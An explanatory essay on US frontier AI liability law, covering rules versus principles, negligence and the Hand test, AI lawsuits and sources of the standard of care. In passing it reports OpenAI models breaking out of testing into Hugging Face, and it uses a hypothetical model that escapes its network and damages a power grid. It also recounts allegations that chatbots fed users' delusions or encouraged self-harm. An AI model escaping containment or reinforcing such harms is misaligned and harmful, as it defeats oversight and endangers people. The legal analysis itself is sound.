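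A developer that wants to release a model will naturally favor a reading of "reasonable" that allows it, and can pay for advice that supports that reading. *Probabilistic Compliance*, a law journal article on uncertain legal requirements, argues that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time, and that firms tend to take more compliant positions when the law is less uncertain. Detailed rules don't remove this problem, because lawyers look for loopholes in them too. But a dispute over whether a company ran a required test is usually easier to settle than one over whether its testing was reasonable.

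Legal advice also costs small firms a larger share of their revenue. A $200,000 legal opinion would be 0.04 percent of $500 million in annual revenue, but 2 percent of $10 million. Frontier laws mostly spare small companies by setting high thresholds. If legislators lowered those thresholds to cover the cheap, specialised models that worried Newsom, they would have a stronger reason to write detailed rules.

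None of this helps much if the rule requires the wrong thing. Rules often cover some harmless conduct and miss some dangerous conduct. They can also encourage cheating. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen diesel scandal as an example.

### Black's seven paradoxes

Open duties also have failings. Schuett and colleagues draw on the British legal scholar Julia Black, whose *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008) identified seven paradoxes in financial regulation based on broad principles, such as a duty to treat customers fairly.

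The interpretive paradox is that general principles can become precise. Regulators publish guidance and punish some firms, and advisers treat each guide and case as a new requirement. Firms then face many informal rules that no legislature has approved. The annual state guidance under SB 1047 could have become informal rules in the same way.

In the compliance paradox, firms free to choose their own methods may all choose the same cautious one, because copying a competitor is safer than defending something new. SB 1047 would have encouraged this by telling courts to compare a developer's protocol with those of companies with similar models. Such copying weakens one of the main arguments for open duties, that they reward companies for inventing better safeguards.

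Firms ignore principles that nobody enforces, but they will demand detailed rules if a regulator punishes them for honest mistakes about an unclear duty. Anthropic's letters on SB 1047 only partly fit this pattern, because the company asked for limits on officials' powers rather than rules about testing.

Three of the paradoxes concern communication and how firms work internally. Broad principles can help regulators and firms discuss what the law is for, but can also hide that the two sides mean different things by the same words. They leave room for a firm's managers and compliance staff to design their own controls, but may give those people more decisions than they can handle. They can encourage a firm to ask what is right, or lead it to treat that question as a calculation of legal risk.

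The last paradox is that broad principles are supposed to build trust between regulator and firm, but they work well only if some trust already exists. A developer will not describe a troubling test result candidly if it expects the regulator to use every admission against it, and a regulator will not accept a company's judgement if it suspects the company of hiding results. A new AI regulator would start without that trust, which makes this paradox the hardest for frontier AI law to avoid.

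### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues would start with broad principles and make the law more specific as good practice emerges and regulators gain expertise. They offer two sets of questions for deciding how specific a requirement should be.

One set of factors limits how detailed the rule should be: how well people understand the risk, whether a particular action would clearly reduce it, how important legal certainty is, and whether firms already have reason to pursue the law's aim. Other factors help decide whether a legislature, a regulator or a standards body should fill in the detail: who has the knowledge, who can revise the text quickly, whose incentives match the public interest, and whether someone can supervise the body that does the work.

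The principles would come with intensive supervision. Before releasing a system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators would need access to company information and the power to correct bad practices, and some might work permanently in developers' offices. Independent bodies would test models and check whether companies had followed their own policies.

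The law can also move from detailed rules towards principles, as American nuclear regulation began to do in the 1990s. But nuclear regulators initially knew more than the industry, because the military had developed the technology, whereas AI regulators start out knowing less than the companies.

The proposal depends on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that more detailed rules might be better if any of them is wrong:

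- The risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Frontier developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives don't match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Developers can handle legal uncertainty.

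Lawmakers still act as though severe AI risks are hard to specify and safety practices are immature. SB 53, passed a year after the 2024 chapter, lets developers choose their own danger thresholds. China's standard sets numerical pass marks for harmful text, but not for cyberattacks or loss of control. This is only weak evidence that the two assumptions are true, since a light-touch law also suits the industry. But it does suggest that whether an open duty or a detailed rule works better depends on the risk, and that regulators can write detailed tests sooner for harms that a person can recognise by reading a model's answer.

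Developers still have advantages in safety research, including unrestricted access to their own models and the ability to pay high salaries. Schuett and colleagues also point out that OpenAI developed a widely used method of training models on human feedback. But a developer that can invent safeguards may still do too little safety work. For example, it may know best how to test a model but stop testing too early because a competitor is about to release one.

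The mismatch of incentives therefore supports outside oversight, but as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't settle the choice between principles and rules. A company that puts profit first may interpret a principle in its own favour, or obey a rule to the letter while defeating its purpose.

Leaving methods to companies makes sense at first if regulators lack expertise, but Schuett and colleagues called for building that expertise urgently. Without it, the government cannot make the law more specific later or tell whether the companies' choices are good. California has followed only part of this approach. Legislators dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division from SB 1047, and SB 53 relies on company plans and disclosure.

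The assumption that regulators can judge adequacy is the weakest of the seven. Schuett and colleagues say judging safety practices is "significantly easier" than specifying them, and that regulators can ask independent experts for help. Judging may be easier when a company has made an obvious mistake, but a reviewer must also notice tests nobody ran and methods of attack nobody considered. That takes much of the knowledge needed to write a good rule.

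Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) give further reason for doubt in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, although three of them also worked on the earlier chapter. They favour safety cases but describe the methods for frontier AI as early-stage, and say regulators still need the capacity to review safety cases. They also note critics' concern that safety cases create false assurance, and find little empirical evidence that they work in any industry, though practitioners mostly think they do. Their sketch of a safety case sets a limit of one in ten million per year on the chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people. A regulator could check far more easily that a developer had stated such a limit than that the model met it.

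SB 53 hardly tests this assumption, because an official can find that a company broke its own framework without deciding whether the framework was any good. SB 1047 would have been a better test, because private auditors and eventually judges would have had to decide whether a developer's care was reasonable.

Large developers can handle the uncertainty of an open duty because they can pay for lawyers and safety staff. SB 53's framework requirement applies only to such companies. Schuett and colleagues also assumed that developers could handle it, based on the size and wealth of a handful of companies. The assumption is weaker for smaller businesses, and SB 1047 would have covered some companies that spent just over $10 million on fine-tuning someone else's model.

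A firm that can survive legal uncertainty may still respond badly to it. In Calfee and Craswell's model, even a firm that can easily pay its lawyers and bear risk takes too much or too little care. For an open duty to work, developers must be able to predict that better testing will improve their position with a regulator or court, and being rich doesn't help them predict this if the decisions are erratic.

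### Which requirements could be rules now

A requirement is ready to become a detailed rule if a specific action clearly helps, the rule will stay useful long enough to justify the effort of writing it, and an outsider can check compliance. Schuett and colleagues applied these criteria to nine safety practices that the British government listed in 2023. In most of them, only some parts are ready to become detailed rules.

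| Area | Ready to be a rule | Better left open for now |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Deadline, recipient and contents | Whether a borderline event counts |
| Information about models | List of facts to disclose | Argument that the model is safe enough |
| Reports of flaws by outsiders | Reporting channel and protection for researchers | When to publish flaws in the model itself |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Use of an established labelling format | Marks that survive tampering |
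| Security | Basic controls on access to model weights | Defences against new attacks on AI systems |
| Safety frameworks | Duty to write, publish and follow one | Danger thresholds and matching safeguards |
| Evaluations | Duty to test before release and keep records | Choice of tests and what result is good enough |
| Prevention of misuse | Retention of usage records | Filters and training methods |
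| Training data | Record of checks carried out | Which data to remove |
| Safety research | Basic access for outside researchers | Topics and spending |

Incident-reporting deadlines are the easiest case for a detailed rule. A late report causes the same problem whatever the model's design, and anyone can check whether a report is late by comparing two dates. Legislators could choose between SB 1047's 72 hours and the 15 days Anthropic requested without knowing how to make a model safe.

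Disclosure is almost as straightforward. Governments know roughly what information they want, and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it, so a general duty to be transparent would produce vague reports. Schuett and colleagues would let regulators specify what companies must disclose, because regulators routinely collect information and standards bodies are more open to industry influence.

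Security falls between the areas that suit a detailed rule and those that suit an open duty. Governments have long experience of protecting secrets from spies and thieves, so their experts can help write basic requirements for AI companies. But the details depend heavily on each company's systems, and researchers are still learning which attacks on AI models are practical. The law could require strict control over who can copy model weights and leave the broader defence to an open duty.

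Schuett and colleagues favour fairly specific requirements for labelling AI-generated content because technical formats already exist. They acknowledge that people can tamper with some watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify content as AI-made. A rule could make honest companies label their output consistently, but regulators should not yet treat a missing mark as proof that a person made the content.

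For evaluations, it helps to require the tests by rule and leave the method to an open duty. In a survey of 51 specialists in AI safety and governance cited by Schuett and colleagues, 98 percent agreed that leading AI companies should test for dangerous capabilities and commission outside teams to attack their models before release. That is enough agreement to support a rule requiring both, but there is no similar agreement on how to do them. Testers have to draw out abilities that a model doesn't show in ordinary use, by giving it tools, changing its instructions or training it further, and the best technique can differ from one model to the next. If a law specified today's technique, a developer could comply and still miss dangerous capabilities in its next model.

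## How a court decides whether care was reasonable

Under an open duty, a court may have to decide whether a developer was careless to skip a precaution that no statute mentions. In an ordinary negligence suit, a jury usually makes that decision, and the victim must show that the claim is more likely true than not. The legal scholar Bryan Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that a jury would compare the developer with a reasonably prudent person doing the same kind of work. An AI engineer could not plead ignorance of a common safety technique, but would not have to adopt cutting-edge research that few people used in practice.

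### The Hand test

The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known formula for this comparison in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke away from a pier in New York Harbor. A company should take a precaution if:

cost of the precaution < fall in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a developer plans to let a new model operate software tools inside a restricted network. Its engineers propose a $2 million review of the barriers that keep the model inside. An escape would cause $500 million of damage to other people. The engineers put the chance of an escape at 1 percent without the review and 0.4 percent with it. The review therefore reduces the expected damage by 0.6 percent of $500 million, or $3 million. That is more than the review costs, so omitting it is negligent.

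If the review were ten times less effective and lowered the chance only from 1 percent to 0.94 percent, the expected saving would fall to $300,000, and a sensible company could skip the review. The review breaks even if it lowers the chance by 0.4 percentage points. Nobody can observe a difference that small in the chance of an event that has never happened at the company, so the verdict depends on whose estimate the jury believes.

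The formula applies to each precaution separately. A developer that had spent $50 million on safety would still be negligent if it skipped a $2 million review that would have reduced expected harm by $3 million. The formula also includes everyone's losses, even those of people who have never dealt with the company.

Juries rarely put numbers into the formula. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a sceptical commentary, lists the same elements as factors that courts weigh: the foreseeable risks, the gravity of the potential harm and the burden of adequate safeguards. The formula is still helpful because it identifies the evidence that could change the outcome.

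### Foreseeable harm

A company only has to guard against harm that a sensible person would have foreseen. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) illustrates this with an English case from 1837, *Vaughan v. Menlove*. A man's neighbours repeatedly warned him that his haystack might catch fire. It did, and the fire damaged nearby buildings. The court held him liable even though he had honestly thought the stack was safe.

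Ketan Ramakrishnan and his co-authors point out in Lawfare that many AI experts have described serious forms of misuse and that many frontier developers acknowledge the possibility themselves. A company whose safety framework lists cyberattacks as a danger would have trouble calling one unforeseeable. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing in July 2026, developers would also struggle to argue that nobody could have imagined a model leaving its test environment.

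According to Choi, the general nature of the harm must have been foreseeable, but not the exact sequence of events. Courts have sometimes treated hijackers as a foreseeable danger. A developer has a better defence if someone else retrained the model and it then behaved very differently.

In two lawsuits against OpenAI, much depends on what the company knew. *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) excerpts the complaint of a woman who alleges that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions while he stalked her. She also alleges that OpenAI's automated system deactivated his account for activity involving mass-casualty weapons, that an employee restored it the next day, and that the company took no action after she reported him. In the other lawsuit, over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have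 known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI would have difficulty making the same argument in the stalking case if the allegations there are true.

### Industry custom and The T.J. Hooper

Developers are likely to defend a missing precaution by saying that their competitors don't take it either. American courts have treated this defence with caution since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which tugs without working radio receivers missed reports of an approaching storm and lost the barges they were towing. Some crews carried radios at the time, but the industry as a whole had not adopted them. Hand, who also wrote this opinion, still held the owners negligent because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" behind the available technology.

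In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) read the decision as comparing the cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo. Hand turned essentially the same reasoning into a formula 15 years later.

Custom can still be evidence that a precaution is practical and that people in the industry expect it. But it tends to hurt careless companies more than it helps average ones. Ramakrishnan and his co-authors note that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence, while a company that does follow them can still lose.

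Courts should give custom less weight in AI than in older industries. Hurwitz and Lu argue that courts respect custom largely because it reflects the lessons of long experience. Frontier developers have had only a few years to learn from accidents, and a small number of companies can create an industry practice by copying one another.

### Why medicine is different

Courts defer much more to custom when they judge doctors. A doctor generally meets the standard of care by doing what competent members of the profession do, and other doctors testify about what that is. A doctor can also meet the standard by following a minority school of thought, even if most doctors strongly disagree with it.

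Choi suggests this approach might suit AI better than ordinary reasonable care, because developers' practices change quickly and people disagree about which are best. He doesn't regard it as self-regulation, because AI experts would have to describe their industry's practices in court, which would make those practices more public, and courts could still punish obviously unacceptable conduct. He would like someone to compile a list of the worst AI development practices, as organisations already do for cybersecurity.

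The comparison with medicine has a serious weakness. Doctors need a licence, and a licensing board can discipline them even if no patient sues. AI engineers have no equivalent, so Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to be less willing to assume that whatever AI companies do is reasonable. Deferring to industry practice would also be risky because there are so few frontier developers that they could lower the legal standard by all dropping the same test.

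The history of X-rays suggests that lawsuits can change custom even in medicine. Many doctors were wary of the new images in the 1890s, but courts began to admit them as evidence within two years of their first medical use. Surgeons were soon advised to take X-rays in difficult cases, if only to protect themselves in court, and the practice became standard. Developers might adopt a new safety evaluation to protect themselves in the same way. It would spread quickly, but it would improve safety only if it was a good test.

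### Technical standards in 107 cases

A developer might hope that following a published technical standard would be enough to show reasonable care. Hurwitz and Lu looked at how American courts have treated these standards in cases about technology. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability", then reviewed the results by hand and kept the 107 cases that discussed the subject in substance. These included disputes about ladders, bicycle helmets, forklifts and power lines.

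In the cases studied, complying with a technical standard almost never proved conclusively that a company had taken reasonable care, and breaching one was rarely enough by itself to prove negligence. In a 2022 case about a machine, for example, a federal court in Georgia let the jury consider international engineering standards as one factor but would not tell it that a violation was automatically negligent. Plaintiffs sometimes succeeded against a company that had complied by showing that the standard was too weak or did not address the danger that hurt them.

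Requirements with legal force had more effect. In a Michigan case against an electricity company, the court treated an industry safety code and the company's internal rules as evidence of negligence, but the company's breach of a government permit helped establish negligence directly. Courts can do this when someone breaks a specific statutory rule meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. They cannot do it with an open duty of reasonable care, because they must decide what was reasonable before they can tell whether a company broke the duty.

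The type of claim also matters. In Pennsylvania, a manufacturer sued for a defective design under strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, cannot defend the design by showing that it met industry standards, because the courts there want juries to look at the product rather than at how carefully the company behaved. Many AI lawsuits combine negligence and product liability claims, so the same safety documents could help a developer defend against the negligence claim but be inadmissible on the product liability claim.

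Hurwitz and Lu acknowledge that their survey covers only reported decisions, mixes states with different laws, and is too small for statistical analysis. They offer it as a guide to recurring issues and don't count how many cases went each way, so "almost never" is a reading of the cases, not a measured rate.

They also gave their case summaries and an outline of the article to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which looked for further patterns and drafted both the survey and the part on AI liability. Hurwitz then revised the draft. The two had asked the model whether it was inventing anything and told it to find a false citation, but at least one error survived. A footnote cites "Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.", which merges the names of two separate cases in the survey. The main finding is still credible because it agrees with *The T.J. Hooper* and the established case law, but it is safer to check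 the decision itself before relying on a finer point.

### An average protocol, faithfully followed

A court applying SB 1047's four considerations would have reasoned similarly. Suppose a developer called Fernhill has followed every step of its safety protocol, which is average for companies with similarly capable models. The protocol omits the $2 million containment review that two of Fernhill's five competitors carry out. Fernhill's model gets out of its network and damages a regional power grid, causing $500 million in losses, and the Attorney General sues.

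Fernhill's strongest point is that it followed its own safety protocol, since a company that ignores its own rules often gives the other side evidence of negligence. The comparison with competitors helps Fernhill less because, although it is no worse than most of them, two had shown that the review was practical.

To judge the protocol's quality, the court would have to consider what the protocol left out. Fernhill should have included the review if it would have lowered the risk by 0.6 percentage points, no matter how many competitors did without it. If the reduction would have been only 0.06 points, leaving the review out was defensible.

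Because experts disagree about that number, the case could depend on how thoroughly Fernhill had investigated the risk. If its engineers had estimated the benefit of a review, recorded their reasons and decided that the money would do more good elsewhere, the court could accept the decision as careful even if the estimate later looked wrong. But if an engineer had proposed the review and no manager had replied, Fernhill would have little evidence of care except that most competitors had also skipped the review.

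Fernhill would probably win in the first situation and lose in the second. It could not be sure of either result in advance, because the bill assigned no weights to the four considerations. But it would have had good reason to study the question properly and keep the records.

### Causation through other people and other machines

The victim must prove both that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. When a criminal uses a model, courts generally treat the crime as breaking the causal link if the developer could not have foreseen it. Even a foreseeable crime does not always make the developer liable. Ramakrishnan and his co-authors note that some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability partly because they thought imposing it would be bad for society, and that states could disagree about AI developers in the same way. Some victims will never be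 able to argue causation at all. For example, a person whose bank password was stolen may not learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model.

Causation can also defeat a claim even when the Hand test favours the victim. In the original example, the review cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.4 percent, so it would prevent 60 percent of escapes. A victim with no other evidence could say that it would probably have prevented this one. Suppose instead that a cheaper review, costing $1 million, would cut the risk only to 0.6 percent. It saves $2 million in expectation, so skipping it is negligent. But it prevents only 40 percent of escapes, so the victim cannot show that it would probably have made a difference. A developer could skip many worthwhile precautions like this one without ever owing damages. SB 1047 would have reduced this problem by letting the Attorney General seek a court order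 before any harm occurred.

AI systems that act on their own can make it harder to decide who is responsible for harm. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates several other AI agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents, the user gave a harmless instruction, and the developer can say that it supplied a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine the system's design, including its safety features, for evidence of the choices people made when they built and deployed it.

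Choi is less worried about this problem in negligence cases. He is not persuaded by the argument that the model was an independent actor that broke the chain of causation. He writes that a developer that releases an unpredictable system without proper controls probably remains directly responsible. Unpredictable behaviour may therefore be a reason to take more care.

### Experts, hindsight and very large losses

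Jurors cannot judge a containment review or a safety evaluation without help, so both sides hire experts. Federal judges first check that the experts' methods are reliable. In the cases Hurwitz and Lu reviewed, technical standards often mattered most during this check. One judge excluded an expert who had listed the relevant standards but never applied them. Another criticised an expert for ignoring a published test.

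An AI expert will often find no standard that fits the problem and have to borrow one from cybersecurity or ordinary software. Some courts have allowed experts to use "equivalent" standards if they explain the choice. Choi points out that the National Institute of Standards and Technology acknowledges in its own AI framework a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". Two competent experts could therefore honestly estimate the benefit of Fernhill's review differently, one at 0.6 points and the other at 0.06.

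Hindsight makes such disagreements harder to resolve fairly. People who know that an accident happened tend to think it was more likely than it seemed beforehand. The less effective review removes 6 percent of the risk. If jurors think the original risk was 10 percent when it was really 1 percent, they will value that review at $3 million instead of $300,000, and will wrongly find the company negligent.

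Courts have some protections against this. The Mississippi Supreme Court would not accept an engineering standard published in 1975 as proof of what the industry knew in 1974. A federal appeals court did let a plaintiff use a later standard, but only to show that a safer design had been possible. Judges will often have to separate what was known from what was possible in AI cases, because developers keep changing their models. A safeguard added a week after an accident may have been feasible before it, but courts are wary of treating repairs as proof of fault because doing so could discourage them.

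A company's limited ability to pay can also weaken its incentive to take the care the Hand test requires. If Fernhill were worth only $100 million, skipping the review would add at most 1 percent of that, or $1 million, to its expected damages, which is half the price of the review. Judges also sometimes limit liability they consider enormous or indeterminate.

A US statute deals with losses on this scale from reactor accidents. It caps what the nuclear industry must pay at the insurance available to it, so that victims receive money quickly. Kierans and colleagues note that the cap doesn't reduce the damage an accident could do, and that someone else must bear any loss above it.

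### For and against relying on negligence

Choi favours negligence because it focuses on the people who design, test and maintain AI systems. He argues that laws based on a model's computing power let engineers distance themselves from the harm they cause. He admits that "reasonable" works poorly as a standard when experts are deeply divided, and that decades of attempts to define reasonable software development have largely failed. He is more hopeful about AI because commercial developers use fairly similar methods and form a small community, which should make agreement easier.

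Ramakrishnan and his co-authors emphasise flexibility, since a court can consider what one company knew and did without writing a rule for the whole industry in advance. Companies may also find it harder to influence courts across many states than a single agency. Meeting a regulator's requirements is usually not a complete defence, so companies have a reason to do more than the minimum.

If forced to choose, they would probably still prefer regulation to negligence law, because court cases can take years or decades and most end in settlements that create no new law. They see negligence law as a stopgap until regulation is in place and a supplement to it afterwards.

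A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that even this may be premature. Judges without technical expertise could shape AI development in ways they did not intend, while society is still working out what to expect of AI. State attorneys general may also lack this expertise, and small firms could struggle to follow different rules in dozens of states. The commentary favors clear, uniform rules from Congress.

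The warning about expertise is fair, and Fernhill's case shows that a court might badly need it. But Congress would need expertise too, and negligence law already applies while Congress deliberates. The commentary accepts that court rulings are likely to be the default without federal rules, and it calls lawsuits such as the one against Character.AI "unquestionably warranted".

### The AI lawsuits so far

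Megan Garcia brought that lawsuit after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide in February 2024. In May 2025, a federal court refused to dismiss her main claims against the company and Google. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the court treated the chatbot as a product because her claims concerned specific design features, and it was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The ruling did not decide whether anyone had been careless.

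No jury answered that question, because Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, as Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* reports. The terms were not public. Hurwitz and Lu observe that early settlements like this one may lead companies to change their practices but deprive other courts of a precedent.

In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, encouraged suicidal thinking or told people how to harm themselves. The plaintiffs say the company rushed ChatGPT to market without enough safety testing. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", which could defeat the product liability claims if the court agrees. The negligence claims would not depend on that label, because a company can also be negligent in providing a service.

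A related federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his delusions. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg let the suit by Soelberg's estate continue alongside a state case brought for his mother's estate (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). He considered whether the two cases overlapped too much and did not decide what care OpenAI owed Soelberg or his mother.

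The claims have also become more varied. A Florida pastor blames ChatGPT's medical advice for a delay in treatment that ended in a massive blood clot in his lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of ignoring internal and external safety warnings, according to Jacobs in *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

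The cases most relevant to critical harms concern people whom a ChatGPT user allegedly hurt, including the stalking victim, Soelberg's mother and the victims at Florida State University. Like the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack, they had no control over how someone else used the model. Courts have often held that a company has no duty to stop other people's crimes unless it had a special relationship with them or increased the danger. If judges apply that rule to chatbots, some of these cases could end before a jury considers whether OpenAI was careful. A statute can remove this obstacle by stating that developers owe the duty. SB 1047 did so for critical harms, though only the Attorney General could have enforced it.

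## Who fills in the standard and how it is updated

Courts can say what reasonable care required in a past case, but a safety team needs to know what it requires before the next release. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how their frameworks incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". In September 2026, California passed a law on private bodies that assess AI systems, which are another source for the standard of care.

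### Industry custom

Frontier developers write much of the standard's current content themselves, in their safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by May 2024. That month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish frameworks of their own. Such frameworks had become close to an industry custom within a year of Anthropic's policy. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes reports on how its members write frameworks and test models.

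Custom can change this fast because a company needs nobody's permission to rewrite its framework. If a large developer makes a material change, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve the change.

Industry custom can loosen just as fast. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's original policy had committed the company to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version also added published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

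Four months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a law that would let the government block the release of models that fail safety tests. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill on private verifiers, quotes the essay at length. The two positions are consistent, because a company may be unwilling to stop while its competitors continue but willing to accept a rule that stops everyone.

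Judging a developer against its peers can lock in a weak norm. In the earlier example, two of Fernhill's five competitors carried out a $2 million containment review and Fernhill did not. If those two dropped the review, Fernhill's protocol would match the whole industry's, even though its model would be just as likely to escape. None of the six would have much reason to bring the review back, because the first to do so would pay $2 million and give future plaintiffs evidence that the precaution was practical.

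A court can resist this by asking whether a precaution was worth its cost, as Hand did in *The T.J. Hooper*. It can also look at what companies used to do. An abandoned safeguard shows that the developer knew about it and once thought it feasible. A written promise is weaker evidence, because the company may never have had to carry it out.

### Official guidance

The main American source of official guidance is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NIST to develop a framework for managing AI risk. NIST published the framework in January 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, which tests models and drafts guidance on evaluating them.

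Government scientists can draw on many companies' experience and have no model of their own to sell. But guidance meant for every business that uses AI has to be general. NIST's framework sets out steps for identifying, measuring and managing risks, but expressly leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. A developer could follow every step and still have no official answer on whether its model was safe enough to release.

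Guidance can also change for reasons unrelated to safety evidence. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. These topics matter little to critical harms, but the instruction showed that a new administration can order changes to a technical document. A state that ties its law to "the most recent version" of federal guidance accepts such changes in advance.

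### Consensus technical standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) develops standards through committees of experts from national standards bodies. ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, and it reviews each one at least every five years. Its best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023 and covers how an organisation should manage its AI work. It resembles a management-based rule and sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

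The California Chamber of Commerce prefers this process to a small state commission. In comments that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted, it praised standards bodies for convening thousands of experts "over many years". Broad participation makes it harder for one company to write the rules and makes the standard easier to apply across borders. But a frontier developer may release several generations of models while a standard is being written. A committee that needs broad agreement also tends to settle on what most members already do, and companies can afford to send more people to meetings than charities or universities can.

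A law that depends on standards can be delayed when they arrive late, as parts of the EU's AI Act were. The Act presumes that a company meets certain requirements if it follows the official European standards for them. In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards for high-risk uses, such as hiring, by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards weren't ready. Frontier models fall under a separate code of practice, which outside experts drafted in less than a year.

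### Private verifiers

A private verifier checks a company's AI system or safety controls against a set of criteria, which the verifier may have written itself. If so, it can revise them as soon as its staff learn something new, without waiting for a legislature or an international committee.

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield set out the most ambitious version in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government would set the results it wanted and license private regulators that could show they would achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. Regulators would compete to find cheaper or better ways to reach the government's goals.

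Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Government would authorise private bodies to certify developers, and a certified developer would get protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. That protection is the incentive to take part, whereas in Hadfield's version the law requires companies to take part.

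Fathom, which sponsored SB 813 and counts Ball among its fellows, argues that negligence suits are slow and lack expert judgment. A juror might have to assess which evaluations a company should have chosen ten years earlier. By then, Fathom argues, companies would probably learn nothing useful about current practice from the verdict. Fathom wants experts to update standards of care constantly and companies to have a clear, affordable way to meet them.

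That is a good argument for having experts write the content, but not necessarily for protecting a company in court when it meets their criteria.

### How much an audit counts in court

Suppose a private verifier had audited Fernhill and certified its model before the escape, without noticing that the containment review was missing. The company that runs the damaged power grid sues Fernhill for negligence over its $500 million loss. A legislature could give the audit any of three weights in the lawsuit.

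| Weight of the audit | What Fernhill must prove | What the grid company must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | Nothing, but it may show the jury the audit | Fernhill probably took too little care |
| Rebuttable presumption | The model was certified | Enough to overcome the presumption, and that Fernhill probably took too little care |
| Safe harbour | The model was certified when the loss occurred | An exception applies, such as intentional misconduct |

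In the first two cases, the grid company must also prove that Fernhill's carelessness caused its loss.

If the audit is only evidence, the trial proceeds much as it would have without it. Fernhill says that qualified outsiders examined its controls and were satisfied. The grid company replies that the auditors never looked at containment. The jury might give the audit great weight or none. If the auditors had flagged the missing review, their report would be the grid company's best evidence.

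How much a rebuttable presumption would help Fernhill depends on its wording. Under California law, some presumptions require the other side only to produce some contrary evidence, while others require it to prove the opposite. The weaker kind changes little in a negligence suit, because the injured party already has to produce evidence of carelessness and persuade the jury. Expert testimony that the review was cheap and effective would probably be enough to remove the presumption. It would matter more if the grid company couldn't find out what Fernhill had done and asked the jury to infer carelessness from the escape itself. A legislature could also make the presumption much stronger by requiring "clear and convincing" evidence to overcome it.

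Under a safe harbour, the expert's testimony doesn't matter. If Fernhill proves that its certificate was valid and covered the model, the claim fails even if it was careless to leave out the review.

### State defences for following NIST guidance

Texas gives NIST guidance some legal weight, but doesn't make it a safe harbour from negligence claims. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain intentional misuses of AI, such as developing a system to encourage self-harm. A company has a defence if it both discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI supplement or another recognised framework. The defence applies to actions by the state's attorney general under the act, so it doesn't protect Fernhill from a claim by the grid company.

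Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, had a similar defence for algorithmic discrimination. To use it, a company had to discover and cure the violation, and otherwise comply with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable one.

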